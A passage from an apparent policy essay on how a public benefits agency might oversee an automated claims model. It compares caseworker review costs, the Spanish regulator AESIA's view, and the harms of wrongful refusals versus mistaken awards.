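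| Automatic award, if the law allows it | Before the run, during it and after payment begins | Managers set limits, a supervisor can stop the run, and an auditor rereads files | Awards above the threshold before payment; a random 5% of the rest soon after | Raise a low award and pay the difference; end a mistaken one from a future date without reclaiming the money |
| Automatic refusal | Blocked before the run | A caseworker treats it as a recommendation and decides | All | If a fault lets a letter out, cancel it, pay what is due and tell the claimant |

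If the model proposes 3,000 refusals a year, reading them in full takes 2,250 hours. If 1,000 of the 7,000 proposed awards are above the threshold, reading those adds 750 hours, and reading the sample of the other 6,000 adds 225. The total is 3,225 hours, slightly less than two people work in a year, whereas reading everything would take more than four people. If the law doesn't allow automatic awards, spending 15 minutes on each of those 6,000 claims adds 1,500 hours, and the agency needs nearly three people.

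AESIA would probably reject the automatic awards. In one of its examples, a system proposes financial aid for families, and AESIA wants a public official to validate every amount, mainly because the decision affects people so much, but also because it isn't urgent. An award that is too low also denies the claimant part of the money, so the limits should allow an automatic award only when it gives her everything she asked for.

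One reason to treat awards and refusals differently is that a wrongful refusal falls entirely on one person, while the cost of a wrongful award is spread across the public. The person refused may have no savings, and she has to discover the mistake and appeal. Reviewing awards can also create wrongful refusals. If 2 per cent of the 6,000 low-risk awards are mistaken, the better reviewers would stop 72 of those 120 mistakes, but they would also overturn about 118 correct awards. The agency could reduce the number of correct awards overturned by requiring a second caseworker to agree before an award becomes a refusal, though this would cost more.

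The hardest objection to answer is that awards are difficult to reverse in practice. Suppose a claimant receives one by mistake, gives up a part-time job that hurts her back, and moves to a more expensive ground-floor flat. Eleven months later, a yearly check finds the error. Ending her payments then does much the same damage as a wrongful refusal, and by now she relies on the money. A caseworker who had read her file at the start might have prevented this. The random sample probably wouldn't have, because it would find only about six of the 120 mistaken awards.

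The agency avoids repeating the worst of Robodebt by promising not to reclaim the money, but the public then pays for the mistakes. At £2,000 each, 120 mistakes cost £240,000 a year, which could have gone to people who qualify. The agency could make automatic awards provisional for three months and have a caseworker read each file before confirming the award. That would limit how long anyone depended on a mistake, but caseworkers would still have to do most of the work later. If the sample shows that many more than 2 per cent of these awards are wrong, the agency should go back to having a caseworker decide each one before payment begins.
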